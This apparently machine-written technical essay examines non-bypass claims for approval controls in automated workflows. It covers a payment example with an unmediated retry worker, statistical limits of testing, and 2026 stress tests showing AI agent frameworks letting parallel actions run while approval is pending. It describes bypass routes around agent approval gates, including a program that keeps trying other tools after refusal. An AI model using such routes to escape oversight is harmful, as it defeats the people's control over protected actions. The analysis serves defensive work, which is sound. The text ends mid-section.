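# Undeclared dependencies and undiscovered bypass paths in governed automated workflows

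## What a non-bypass claim says and how it can be false

Many organisations now let software pay invoices or release new versions of a program, but they seldom let it act freely. A governed workflow is an automated process in which certain effects, called protected effects, may happen only after a control has allowed them. A payment leaving the bank is one such effect. The control is a check or approval step performed by a person or a program.

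A control is of little use if the effect it protects can occur without it. A path is any sequence of steps, by any component, that can produce a protected effect, and a bypass path is one that does not pass through the control. If every path passes through the control, the workflow has complete mediation. A non-bypass claim states that no bypass path exists within a stated scope and under stated assumptions. For example, a firm makes a non-bypass claim when it tells its auditor that no large payment can go out unapproved.

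### A payment workflow with two facts missing

Suppose a firm's software agent reads incoming invoices and proposes payments, and a person approves each payment above €10,000. A payment service, which executes about 50,000 payments a month of all sizes, then instructs the bank. The protected effect is a payment of more than €10,000 leaving the firm's account, and the control is the person's approval. The firm's written description shows only one path, from the agent through the approver and the payment service to the bank, so the non-bypass claim appears true.

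The description leaves out two facts. First, connections to the bank sometimes time out, so an engineer wrote a retry worker, a background program that resends unconfirmed payments. The worker has its own bank credential and sends every payment in its queue without checking whether anyone approved it. Second, the approver sees the supplier's account number on the screen, but the payment service reads it again from the supplier file just before instructing the bank.

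The retry worker is a bypass path, even if for years it resends only payments that somebody has already approved. It would also send a payment that entered the queue through a fault, or one whose approver had since withdrawn approval. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents execute, treats any code path that allows execution without mediation as a violation, whether intentional or accidental, even if the policy would have permitted the action. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for a similar gate, lists retries, alternate credentials and background workers among the routes that need mediation, and warns against a fallback hidden inside ordinary retry logic.

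The account number is a different sort of fault, because here the payment did pass through the control. An approver saw the amount (€40,000), the supplier and the account, and approved the payment. If the supplier file changes before the payment service reads it (the supplier has moved banks, a clerk has mistyped, a fraudster has written in), the money goes to an account that no approver saw. The second reading of the supplier file is an undeclared dependency, something the workflow relies on but its declared description omits. Once the file changes, the approval is stale, meaning that the facts behind it have changed since the approver gave it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same hazard for AI agents in general. An approval may cover an earlier version of an action than the one that finally runs, and so may no longer be valid when the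 system acts on it.

The two faults are connected. The workflow relies on the retry worker and its credential to get payments through when something goes wrong, so these are undeclared dependencies as well. Because nobody declared the credential, nobody asked what its holder could do at the bank, and the path it opens was never listed for checking. The firm's approval records will not reveal the path either. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) points out that a ledger of authorisations cannot be used to discover an effect that bypassed every record the authority keeps. The supplier file can also open a path, because anyone who can edit it can redirect an approved payment to a new account. The editing screen is therefore part of a route to the firm's money, although it belongs to a different system and perhaps a different department.

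Still, either fault can occur without the other. An emergency route for urgent payments is a bypass path if it skips the approval, even if the route is documented. *ZeroGate* accepts emergency routes if they have separately authenticated authority, a record of each use and an explicit scope. An undeclared dependency may leave approvals based on outdated facts without opening a new route.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

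The requirement that nothing bypass a control comes from military computing. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel that advised the US Air Force on sharing one computer among users with different security clearances. Until then, the main defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine, but this does not stop an attacker who is a legitimate user and can write programs. The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use other programs, data or devices against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do.

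Anderson required that such a mechanism be tamperproof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Anderson added that any programs the check does not apply to are part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamperproof and small enough to examine completely. Under this rule, the firm must either send the retry worker's payments through the control or examine the worker as thoroughly as the control itself. It has done neither, because nobody responsible for the control knew that the worker existed.

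Anderson's own example of failure is similar. The hardware of the Honeywell HIS 635 computer confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a sort of reference monitor. But the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, to read or write files, and most of GCOS III ran with the confinement switched off. The check was therefore off when the system was acting on a user's behalf. Even if GCOS III is counted as the monitor, it and its supporting software had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely.

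Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the second requirement the name it still has. Complete mediation is one of their eight design principles, and they put it in a sentence: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They spelled out two consequences, and the payment workflow violates both. The principle covers initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and a retry after a timeout is a form of recovery. It also calls for suspicion of any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since a change in authority must then reach every remembered result. An approval that waits in a queue is a remembered result. (Saltzer and Schroeder had changes in permissions in mind; in the payment example it is the facts behind the permission that change.)

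They also showed how quickly one question about access leads to others. To find out whether a user they call O'Hara can access a file, one must check O'Hara's permissions, then whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. For the firm, asking who can send a payment soon leads to asking who can edit the supplier file, who can add items to the retry queue and who can issue bank credentials.

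The principle has been written into standards more successfully than it has been put into practice. The US federal catalogue of security controls still includes a reference monitor with Anderson's three properties, in nearly the same words. But CSF Tools' *AC-25*, which reproduces the entry, shows that it is not in the low, moderate or high baseline, so organisations adopt it only by choice. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege (giving each program only the rights it needs) had become a staple of security work, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

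### The closure condition

"Every path" is a loose phrase until someone says which paths count. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, offer a version that one can apply to a single action at a time. Their system, SpecHarness, stands between an AI agent and its tools and decides which of the agent's proposed actions may run. They call an action closed if and only if every available path with an equivalent effect is either governed or denied. Write $a$ for the action, $\pi$ for a path and $H$ for the machinery that executes and observes actions:

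$$\text{Closed}(a,H) \iff \forall \pi \in \text{AvailPaths}(H):\ \pi \sim_{\text{eff}} a \Rightarrow \text{Governed}(\pi,a) \lor \text{Denied}(\pi)$$

Under the condition, every available path that can produce an effect equivalent to $a$ must either go through the authorisation procedure for $a$ or be blocked. Let $a$ be the payment of €40,000 to a given supplier at a given account. The action is not closed, because the retry worker can make that payment, no approval step governs the worker, and nothing blocks it. Working from its own description, the firm would have concluded that the action was closed, and its mistake could have been in any term of the formula.

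Li and colleagues define "available" paths relative to $H$, so which paths count as available depends on where the boundary of $H$ is drawn. If the firm draws it around the agent, the approval screen and the payment service, the retry worker falls outside. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) guards against this by counting as "the agent" every process that runs for it, including the code that drives the model and any process that either of them starts. Under that definition, the firm would have to ask on whose behalf the worker runs. Availability also changes with time and circumstance. The worker's path carries no traffic on a day when the bank responds promptly, and a list of paths drawn up in March will not include a worker installed in June.

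The definition of "equivalent effect" can be too narrow or too loose. If the firm defines the effect as a call to its payment service, the analysis misses the retry worker, which sends money by calling the bank directly. The effect has to be defined at the bank account, where the harm would occur, and the definition must also specify whether two payments of €6,000 on one invoice amount to one of €12,000. The definition is too loose if payments count as the same whenever supplier and amount match, because an approval for a payment to one account then seems to cover a payment to another. Software is prone to this error because it usually reduces a request to a standard form before comparing it with an approval. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites tests of an earlier protocol in which that step could remove differences between requests that mattered for security.

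Under Li and colleagues' definition, a path is "governed" only if the system treats it as the action $a$ and puts it through the authorisation procedure for $a$. Suppose the firm discovers the retry worker and has it confirm, before each payment, that an approval exists for the invoice number. The path is still not governed, because this check would pass a payment with a changed amount or account. Having the worker log each payment would not be enough either, since logging does not prevent a payment. Similarly, a path is "denied" only if a mechanism blocks it. Even if a policy document forbids any program other than the payment service to instruct the bank, the path stays open until the bank refuses the worker's credential.

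Some of these errors are easier to find than others. If the firm lists the retry worker but misjudges it, a reviewer can find the entry and dispute the judgement. If the worker is missing from the path inventory, the list or graph that an analysis assumes is complete, the formula still comes out true because it covers only the paths in the inventory. Leaving out a path can only make a non-bypass claim easier to satisfy on paper. *Cross-Interface Authorization* is careful to tie its evidence to a particular version of an inventory of declared routes, and it does not claim that inspecting source code can find every effect a machine might have.

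Li and colleagues also state the limits of their claim. They stress-tested candidate actions before granting any of them closed status, and they make the guarantee conditional on the graph of paths they audited, their relation of equivalent effects, a threat model and a trusted boundary, meaning the set of components they assume to work correctly. They explicitly exclude undeclared external channels. A retry worker with its own bank credential is such a channel, so a claim in their form could be correct as worded while an unapproved payment left the bank. If the firm puts the payment service inside the trusted boundary and doesn't examine it further, nobody will notice the other fault, which is that the service reads the account number a second time.

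Stale approvals have a condition of the same form. In SpecHarness a recorded result $c$ counts as fresh only if everything it depends on still has the version it had when the system recorded the result:

$$\text{Fresh}(c) \iff \forall d \in \text{Deps}(c):\ \text{ver}_c(d) = \text{ver}_{\text{now}}(d)$$

If the approval of the €40,000 payment declares only the invoice and the amount as dependencies, and both still match at execution, the approval counts as fresh even if the supplier file has changed. Li and colleagues, who tested the rule by deliberately changing dependencies, state that it covers only declared ones. The two formulas therefore share a weakness, because each covers only what someone put on a list, and leaving something off makes the claim easier to satisfy.

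### One counterexample is enough

The closure condition is a claim about every path, so a single counterexample, such as the retry worker, refutes it. Confirming it by experience would require showing that no such worker exists anywhere. Successful payments do not show that, because each is evidence only about the path it took. At 50,000 payments a month, the firm collects 600,000 apparent successes a year, and some may have come through the retry worker. When the worker resends a payment that somebody did approve, the approval is on file and the payment looks regular. Saltzer and Schroeder observed more generally that normal use does not reveal unwanted access paths, because normal users do not try them. They called preventing all unauthorised use a negative kind of requirement, which is hard to prove because one must show that one has anticipated every possible threat.

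Deliberate attack is a stronger test than normal use, but it has the same limitation. Anderson considered the "tiger teams" that organisations hired to break into their own systems and concluded that a team's failure would give no basis for calling a system secure. One could say only that its security was unknown. (Anderson noted drily that no known team had yet failed.)

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues more generally that observation can show that something is insecure but never that it is secure. Herley also distinguishes the claim that a bad outcome will not happen from the stronger claim that it cannot. A non-bypass claim is of the stronger kind, so a year without an unapproved payment would not show that one is impossible.

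Non-bypass claims can still be meaningful. If there are finitely many paths and the list is known to be complete, one can check them all, and if the assumptions are explicit, one can sometimes prove the claim from them. Any dispute is then about the list and the assumptions, which is progress because these can be specific enough to disprove. For example, finding a bank credential in another service would disprove the assumption that only the payment service holds one. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to recommend stating a security claim, looking for counterexamples, and revising the claim when one is found.

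Herley's argument also applies to the sceptic. No observation could refute the claim that some undiscovered bypass must exist, and a firm that took it as a reason for more controls would never have a reason to stop adding them. A useful objection is what assurance specialists call a defeater, a specific reason why a claim, or the evidence for it, might be wrong. For example, "The bank lists two active credentials and the description mentions one" is a defeater that somebody can investigate in an afternoon, whereas "Something may be missing from the inventory" gives the firm little to act on. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the firm has taken the available evidence and controls into account, and in this workflow it includes every path that nobody has yet thought to ask about.

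## What passed tests can show in theory

Passed tests cannot prove that no bypass path exists, but under the right conditions they can put an upper bound on how often payments escape the control. The calculation is short, and most of the difficulty is in establishing whether those conditions hold.

### The bound from zero failures

Suppose the firm draws payments at random from real use, tests each one, and records a failure whenever a payment above €10,000 would leave without approval. Call the share of all payments for which this happens the bypass rate, $p$. If the tests are independent, the chance that $n$ of them pass in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A workflow with a high bypass rate is unlikely to survive a long run of tests, so one can look for the rate at which such a run becomes implausible. Statisticians usually set the threshold at 5%, which gives

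$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. The result is a 95% upper bound on the bypass rate. For a 99% bound, the 3 becomes 4.6.

After 1,000 passed tests, the bound is 0.3%, or 150 unapproved payments out of 50,000 a month. The true number may well be zero, but a workflow that let 150 through every month would still have a one in twenty chance of passing all 1,000 tests. The firm needs 150,000 passes to lower the bound to one unapproved payment a month, and 1.8 million to lower it to one a year.

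The conditions are easy to violate. If the firm replays one Monday's payments thousands of times, the tests are not independent, because they all share whatever was true that Monday. The bound also applies only to the version tested, so a new release of the payment service starts the count again. And the tests must be able to recognise a failure. If the retry worker resends only approved payments during the test, every payment passes even though the bypass path is still there. The bound limits only the rate of unapproved payments, so it cannot rule out a bypass path.

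### Extreme reliability and ordinary reliability

The best-known argument against relying on such tests concerns software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) takes a typical requirement, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, and calculates how long a tester would expect to wait to see one failure. The wait is over a million years with a single copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

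They also considered two ways around this. The first is to repair faults as they turn up and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the measured failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed bugs. On the fitted trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other way is redundancy. If two controls each miss one payment in 1,000 and they fail independently, both miss only one in a million. But someone has to establish that the controls are independent, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't do this for very reliable systems. In their example, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing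 would most likely show no joint failure. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. A second approval step at the firm could have the same problem if both steps read the supplier's account number from the same supplier file, because one bad entry would defeat both.

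Testing can still be practical for a payment workflow. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, showing a failure at their required rate takes over a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one that handles a single input a day. The payment service handles slightly more than one payment a minute, and the firm can tolerate far more risk than an airline. At a tenth of a second each, the 1.8 million tests needed for a bound of one unapproved payment a year take 50 hours. A bound of one in a hundred years takes about seven months on one machine, or three weeks on ten.

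Ashmore (2014) took a similar middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case but that this is unlikely to be practical in every case. For the firm, the number of tests is probably a smaller problem than their realism. To run a test in a tenth of a second, it has to replace the human approver with a script and the bank with a simulation, and each replacement makes the tests less like real use.

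### What prior knowledge adds

The 95% in the bound describes how often the method works, not the probability that this particular workflow is safe. To calculate that probability, the firm must also state what it believed before testing and update that belief using Bayes' rule.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued against extreme dependability claims in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that, without strong prior beliefs, a period of failure-free operation gives only about an even chance of another period of the same length. The same reasoning applies to the payment tests. If the firm initially treats every bypass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after $n$ passes the chance that the next $m$ payments also pass is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. After 1,000 passes, the chance is about 50% for the next 1,000 payments and only 2% for a month's 50,000.

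Few firms are that ignorant about their own workflow. Suppose a reviewer has studied the design and believes with probability $\theta$ that it has no bypass path. If there is one, let $q$ be the chance that any given test takes it and so fails. After $n$ passes the reviewer should believe

$$P(\text{no bypass path} \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^n}$$

If $\theta$ is 50% and one test in 100 would take the bypass, 1,000 passes raise the reviewer's confidence that there is no bypass to more than 99.99%. If only one test in 100,000 would take it, the same 1,000 passes raise confidence to just 50.2%. A reviewer who ends up confident that there is no such rare bypass must have got most of that confidence from something other than the tests, such as a proof or a restriction on who holds bank credentials. Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded that a claim of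 extreme reliability that goes far beyond the testing has to rest on strong prior beliefs.

If $q$ is zero, $(1-q)^n$ equals 1 and the reviewer's belief does not move, whether the firm runs a thousand tests or a billion.

### Paths the tests cannot reach

The retry worker could easily have a $q$ of zero. If the firm tests against a simulated bank that always confirms payments immediately, the worker's queue stays empty and no test can take its path. In real use, the bank might fail to confirm one payment in 500, which would send the worker 100 payments a month. The firm could still compute $3/n$ from its passes, but the result would apply only to payments sent to the simulated bank.

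Tests become unrealistic in this way when somebody writes them from the declared description. Nobody listed the retry worker, so nobody thought to simulate the timeout that triggers it. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives a general reason why such gaps go unnoticed, which is that people treat the catalogue of what they have observed as complete and assume that unseen types don't exist. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (2026), a large empirical study, found that a bug's chance of escaping was more strongly associated with a component's history than with its size or complexity. Tests usually examine a snapshot of the code, while the bugs that escape depend on assumptions that built up over years and that no test records, such as an engineer's old fix for bank timeouts.

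The firm can improve its tests by replaying recorded payments, including those that ran into timeouts. These tests cover only what was recorded, so if the firm records payments at the approval screen, it misses any that reached the bank another way.

Other paths can open, but only when several things happen together. Suppose the workflow has 20 components (services, queues, files, credentials) and handles 50,000 payments a month, and that a timeout, a restart or an expired password disturbs each component 1% of the time. If the disturbances are independent, a given set of three components will be disturbed together during one payment in a million, or once every 20 months, and 1,000 random tests have a 0.1% chance of including that case. But there are 1,140 such sets, so about 50 payments a month run while at least three components are disturbed. The workflow is in some unusual state every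 day, though seldom the same one. In practice, a network outage disturbs many components at once, so certain combinations will be much more common than this calculation suggests, and tests run on a quiet day will miss them.

Testers can disturb components deliberately instead of waiting for disturbances to happen by chance. With 20 listed components, 1,330 tests are enough to try every pair and every triple once. But testers can only disturb components they know about. If the inventory omits one component, the test plan leaves out the 20 pairs and 190 triples that include it.

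The calculation also fails when someone searches for a bypass path, because the bypass rate assumes that nothing steers payments toward a particular path. A clerk who learns that the retry queue sends whatever is in it can use that path every time, however rarely ordinary payments take it. Walker (1980), in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*, observed that locks and fences delay an intruder until a guard arrives, whereas someone who knows of a flaw in a computer system can generally exploit it quickly and repeatedly, with little risk of detection. A program can also search for a path without any bad intent, if it keeps trying other tools after the approval step refuses a payment. A bound of one unapproved payment a year offers no protection against such searches, because it covers only payments that bypass approval by accident.

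### Estimating what is still unseen

Counting failures is wasteful when there are none to count, and one can learn more by also recording which kinds of path the tests took. Ecologists have long had a similar problem. After a survey of insects in a forest they want to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a species they have not yet caught. The Good-Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, answers this with the species caught exactly once:

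$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of insects caught and $f_1$ is the number of species caught once, called singletons. If the firm makes 1,000 test runs and eight kinds of path each appear once, the estimated chance that the next run shows a new kind is 8/1,000, or 0.8%. Over a month, about 400 payments would take kinds of path that did not appear in the tests. Most of these may still pass through the approval step properly, so 0.8% is an estimate of the share of payments that take untested kinds of path, and it will usually be well above the bypass rate.

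It may seem odd that the kinds already seen carry information about the others. The reason becomes clearer from the averages. If kind $i$ has probability $p_i$, then

$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}, \qquad E[U] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

where $U$ is the total probability of the kinds still unseen after $n$ runs. The two sums differ only by a factor of $1-p_i$ in each term, and for rare kinds this is almost 1. The estimator is therefore slightly too high on average, without any assumption about how many kinds there are or how common each one is.

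In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this to fuzzing, in which a program generates test inputs automatically. In one campaign, a fuzzer called AFL ran for a week on a library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours it was about eight in ten million. The library never crashed. Since an input that caused a new kind of crash would count as a new path, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals such a crash. Böhme argued that testing can show the absence of bugs with a likelihood that can be estimated, in reply to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who had said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

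The reply is fair, but Böhme notes that the statistical claims hold only for inputs AFL can generate. By the end of the week, AFL had found an estimated 99.7% of the paths it could ever find in that program. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) points out that no analysis of the code alone can determine which parts of a real program are reachable, so such an estimate is hard to check against the truth.

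With the simulated bank, the estimator would mislead the firm more than the $3/n$ bound does. If all 1,000 tests follow the one declared path, there are no singletons and the estimate is zero. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) avoids a zero estimate by setting the singleton count to one whenever it is zero. That is sensible, but the resulting estimate of 0.1% is no better founded than zero when the tests cannot reach the retry worker.

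Drawing the runs from real use partly removes this problem. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, do this with reports from users who try software before its release. Capture-recapture methods estimate how many defects remain, whereas theirs estimates the share of users who will encounter a new one. They stress that each report must be a real encounter, so a list with one entry per bug is not enough. Their upper bound holds only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in 53% of samples with 25 reports, 57% with 50, and 89% with 100, so a firm with a small sample that treats the estimate as a ceiling will be wrong nearly half the time.

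The firm's 0.8% has the same weakness. As a rough guide, a count of eight rare events is compatible with a long-run average of about 14, which would make the chance of a new kind 1.4%. Bounds that hold for every possible mixture of paths are wider still. The estimate becomes less reliable if a tester recalculates it every day and stops as soon as it looks good, because a chance dip can then end the testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound that holds at all times at once with a chosen probability, so a developer can check it after every run and stop whenever it falls below the tolerated level. On records of AI coding agents at work, it was tighter than a simple Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checks.

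Their method assumes that the tests are independent draws from the way people will use the system. Li, Hays and colleagues extend it to tests drawn from a different but known distribution by giving more weight to the cases that the tests under-represent. Weighting cannot account for a case that the tests never include, so the extended method also fails on the simulated bank.

Even a correct estimate gives only a total for all the unseen kinds. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) observes that such measures do not distinguish many extremely rare unseen kinds from a single moderately common one. The firm's 400 payments a month could be spread over hundreds of rare paths, or they could all go through one retry worker, which would be much more worrying but also much easier to fix. The kinds already seen may also be unreliable.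 By the calculation at the start of this section, if a path appeared once and passed, the upper bound on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 95%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which concerns machine-learning systems, therefore sets a minimum number of tests per condition and measures how much of real use occurs under conditions with fewer tests.

### Tests that learn from earlier tests

Most modern fuzzers do not sample inputs independently. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and builds later inputs from it. Human testers do much the same when they follow up a strange result. This finds more faults, but it also makes the chance of finding a particular fault rise during the campaign, so estimates of that chance based on past frequencies are too low.

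In 2018, Böhme tested the estimators on six programs with an adaptive fuzzer and reported reasonably low bias. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for non-adaptive testing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk when the fuzzer is adaptive. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches the permitted level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk down to that level. They proposed new estimators that account for the adaptation.

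In work presented in April 2026, Lee and Böhme found a different error that occurs even when the inputs are independent. Fuzzing studies often count the pieces of code that a run executes, and one run executes many pieces together. In their illustration, the hundredth run enters a rarely visited region and the number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021. The Good-Turing estimate becomes 1,021/100, or about 10, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton. There were three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method cut the median error to about a fifth of Good-Turing's. The firm would have the same problem if it counted individual steps instead of whole paths, since one odd payment could add dozens of new steps.

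The improved estimate is still only a rough guide to actual faults. In four programs, Lee and Böhme found that it was about 40 to 350 times the observed chance of finding a bug, because most newly reached code contains no bug. This error is safe because it leads only to extra testing.

Under adaptive fuzzing, one of the 2021 estimators, which counts only singletons that appeared since the fuzzer last found something new, was too low by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs. Another from the same paper was too high, typically by a factor of 10 to 100, and Lee and Böhme's improvement on it was also too high, but by less. Someone deciding whether to release a workflow can tolerate the high estimates, but the low one could lead them to stop testing while new paths were still appearing at least 100 times as often as estimated.

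The firm can avoid much of this problem by running two sets of tests. In one, a team follows up anything strange and looks for bypass paths by any method, since what it finds is useful however it was found. In the other, the firm calculates the bound and the estimate from a separate batch of payments, which it draws at random from real use and does not adjust in response to results.

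## What controlled tests of approval gates have found

In a controlled test, researchers set up a situation in which an approval step should stop an action, then check whether it does. This lets them test rare cases, such as an unusual payment, without waiting for one to occur. Because they choose the situations, the failure rate in these tests is not an estimate of how often approvals fail in ordinary use. Several teams ran such tests in 2026 on approval steps, or gates, for AI agents.

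### Stress tests of a single system

Li and colleagues tested SpecHarness, their system for authorising an agent's actions. They began with a graph of what the agent could reach: its tools, the code wrapped around them, the interfaces for starting other programs and the places where it could store files. They then ran 1,628 test cases, in eight classes, on the candidate "surfaces", the parts of the system through which a given kind of action can happen. They counted a violation when an action could get past the authorisation step.

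| Class of test | Cases | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 220 | 0 | 0% |
| Malformed proposal | 220 | 0 | 0% |
| Token scope | 220 | 0 | 0% |
| Stale token | 220 | 0 | 0% |
| Alternate path | 176 | 2 | 1.1% |
| Fallback path | 176 | 2 | 1.1% |
| Path handling | 264 | 3 | 1.1% |
| Subprocess | 132 | 4 | 3.0% |
| All classes | 1,628 | 11 | 0.7% |

(A token is a digital permit for an action, a fallback path is a route that a system uses when its usual one fails, and a subprocess is a separate program that a tool starts.)

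None of the eight classes had a violation rate that matched the pooled rate of 0.7%. More than half of the cases, 880, fell in the four classes with no violations, and all 11 violations came from the other 748. If the team had run twice as many cases in those four classes, the pooled rate would have dropped to 0.4% without any change to the system. If they had tested only subprocesses, it would have been 3%. The pooled rate therefore depends partly on how the testers divided cases among the classes. The subprocess row is the most relevant for a firm whose tools start other programs all day. The retry worker in the payment example is also more like the subprocess and fallback classes than direct access.

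The rate for each class is based on very few violations. Four violations in 132 subprocess cases are compatible with a long-run rate from about 1% to 7.5%, so the table is not enough to conclude that subprocesses have a higher rate than alternate paths. The evidence for a difference between subprocesses and direct access is stronger, because if both had the same underlying rate, there would be only about a 2% chance that all four violations would be in subprocess cases.

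With 0 violations in 220 direct-access cases, the $3/n$ bound still allows a violation rate of up to 1.4%. That figure is favourable because it assumes independent random draws, and these cases were designed. All eight class sizes are multiples of 44, as they would be if the testers had tried three to six cases of each class on each of 44 surfaces. If they did, and if a surface that passes one direct-access case tends to pass all five, the 220 cases carry little more information than 44 would, and the bound rises to 6.8%. Both bounds cover only direct access. The system failed 11 cases in other classes, which a test of direct access alone would have missed.

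Li and colleagues narrowed their claim in response to the violations, excluding every path or surface on which they had found one. They report no unresolved bypass on the surfaces that remained. Their main benchmark, a set of 87 tasks in which agents use tools and produce files, had 250 mandatory requirements. Only 110 (44%) kept preventive mediation, in which the system must authorise an action before it runs. For the other 140, the system lets the agent act in isolation and checks the result before accepting it. One surface can serve several requirements, so the 140 are not a count of failures. In a second benchmark, of 1,042 decisions under written guidelines, none of the requirements had preventive mediation.

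Checking the result afterwards is reasonable for a file, because the system can reject it before anyone relies on it. It would be much less useful to the firm, because a €40,000 payment would already have left the account. The checks can also be wrong. Before using them, the team tested 278 candidate checks on 1,946 cases with known answers. They gave the wrong answer in 17 cases, and only 250 of the checks qualified.

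Excluding the surfaces that failed makes the claim more accurate, but the same tests then can't show how reliable the remaining surfaces are. Once the team has removed every surface with a violation, the rest have clean records by construction. A surface that let through 3% of subprocess cases would still pass three of them in a row 91% of the time and so avoid removal. Measuring the reliability of the remaining surfaces would require new cases. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) applies the same caution to its own experiments, treating fixed test suites and reruns after a repair as measures of agreement with a specification, not of the ability to detect unseen faults.

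### What "pause" covers

SpecHarness is a research system, whereas most developers build their agents with a framework, a library of ready-made parts. Many frameworks include an approval gate that pauses the agent until a person decides. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six such frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

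The main tests, which Khan calls probes, do not use an AI model. Each is a very small workflow of ordinary functions that varies only the control under test. An "effect" is a line the workflow writes to a log at the point where a real tool's action would become irreversible. The log records whether the effect happened, when, and how many times. Leaving out the model removes a source of randomness and means that any failure comes from the framework.

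Before running each probe, Khan fixed the condition that would count as a violation, so that the answer could only be yes or no. There were five conditions:

- Another action in the same step takes effect while approval is pending.
- The person rejects, but that action has already taken effect.
- An action that came before the pause happens a second time after approval.
- An action takes effect after the caller has seen that the run is cancelled.
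- An action takes effect after the caller has seen a timeout.

Five of the six frameworks tested had an approval gate that acts before a tool runs, and in all five, another action in the same step could run while approval was pending. The second violation followed automatically, because a rejection cannot undo an action that has already run. These five frameworks represent only four independent designs, since LangGraph.js is a port of LangGraph. The sixth, CrewAI, in the version tested, let people review a tool's work only after the tool had run, so it had no gate for another action to bypass. The results held in at least three separate computing environments.

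Results varied more in the other three conditions. Both versions of LangGraph repeated earlier actions after a pause, because they restart the interrupted step from its beginning. Three other frameworks keep a record of completed work and did not repeat it. All six let some action take effect after a cancellation, but in several of them this depended on how the tool ran. The frameworks differed in four ways on timeouts, and the OpenAI Agents SDK rejects a timeout on a tool that it cannot interrupt. At least some of these failures are therefore avoidable.

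The main finding arises because frameworks run independent branches of a workflow in parallel to save time. An approval gate suspends only its own branch, and the framework finishes the others in the same step. Suppose the firm's agent handles two invoices in one step, and the developer has put an approval gate on the first branch, believing it pauses everything. The agent sends the second payment while the approver is still reading about the first.

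Khan located the boundary more exactly by generating 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with three to eight nodes, one gate and one to three effects. All 577 effects that ran alongside the gate in the same step happened during the pause. None of the 331 effects on parallel branches in later steps did, because the pause stops the framework from starting another step. None of the 363 effects downstream of the gate did either, which is the useful result for a developer because it shows that the gate held every action placed behind it. Overall, 45% of the effects happened during the pause, but that rate reflects only the mixture of workflows that the generator produced.

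When Khan tested LangGraph, another action took effect while one branch of the workflow was waiting. LangGraph's developers write in its documentation, as Khan quotes it, that users can "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which a reader will naturally take to mean that the whole workflow pauses. Khan calls the result a contract mismatch and leaves it to the maintainers to say whether any given case is a bug or a deliberate choice. He ran the same probe on Temporal, an engine for long-running workflows, and got the same result. He did not count this as a mismatch, because nothing in Temporal's documentation implies that waiting in one branch stops the others.

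*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design for business software that deliberately lets an agent continue with other tasks while one of its actions awaits approval, so that a single risky operation does not stop the whole session. This is harmless if the other tasks only read data, or if each protected effect among them has its own gate. The safety of a pause therefore depends on which actions it holds, and a non-bypass claim has to list them.

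### From possible to frequent

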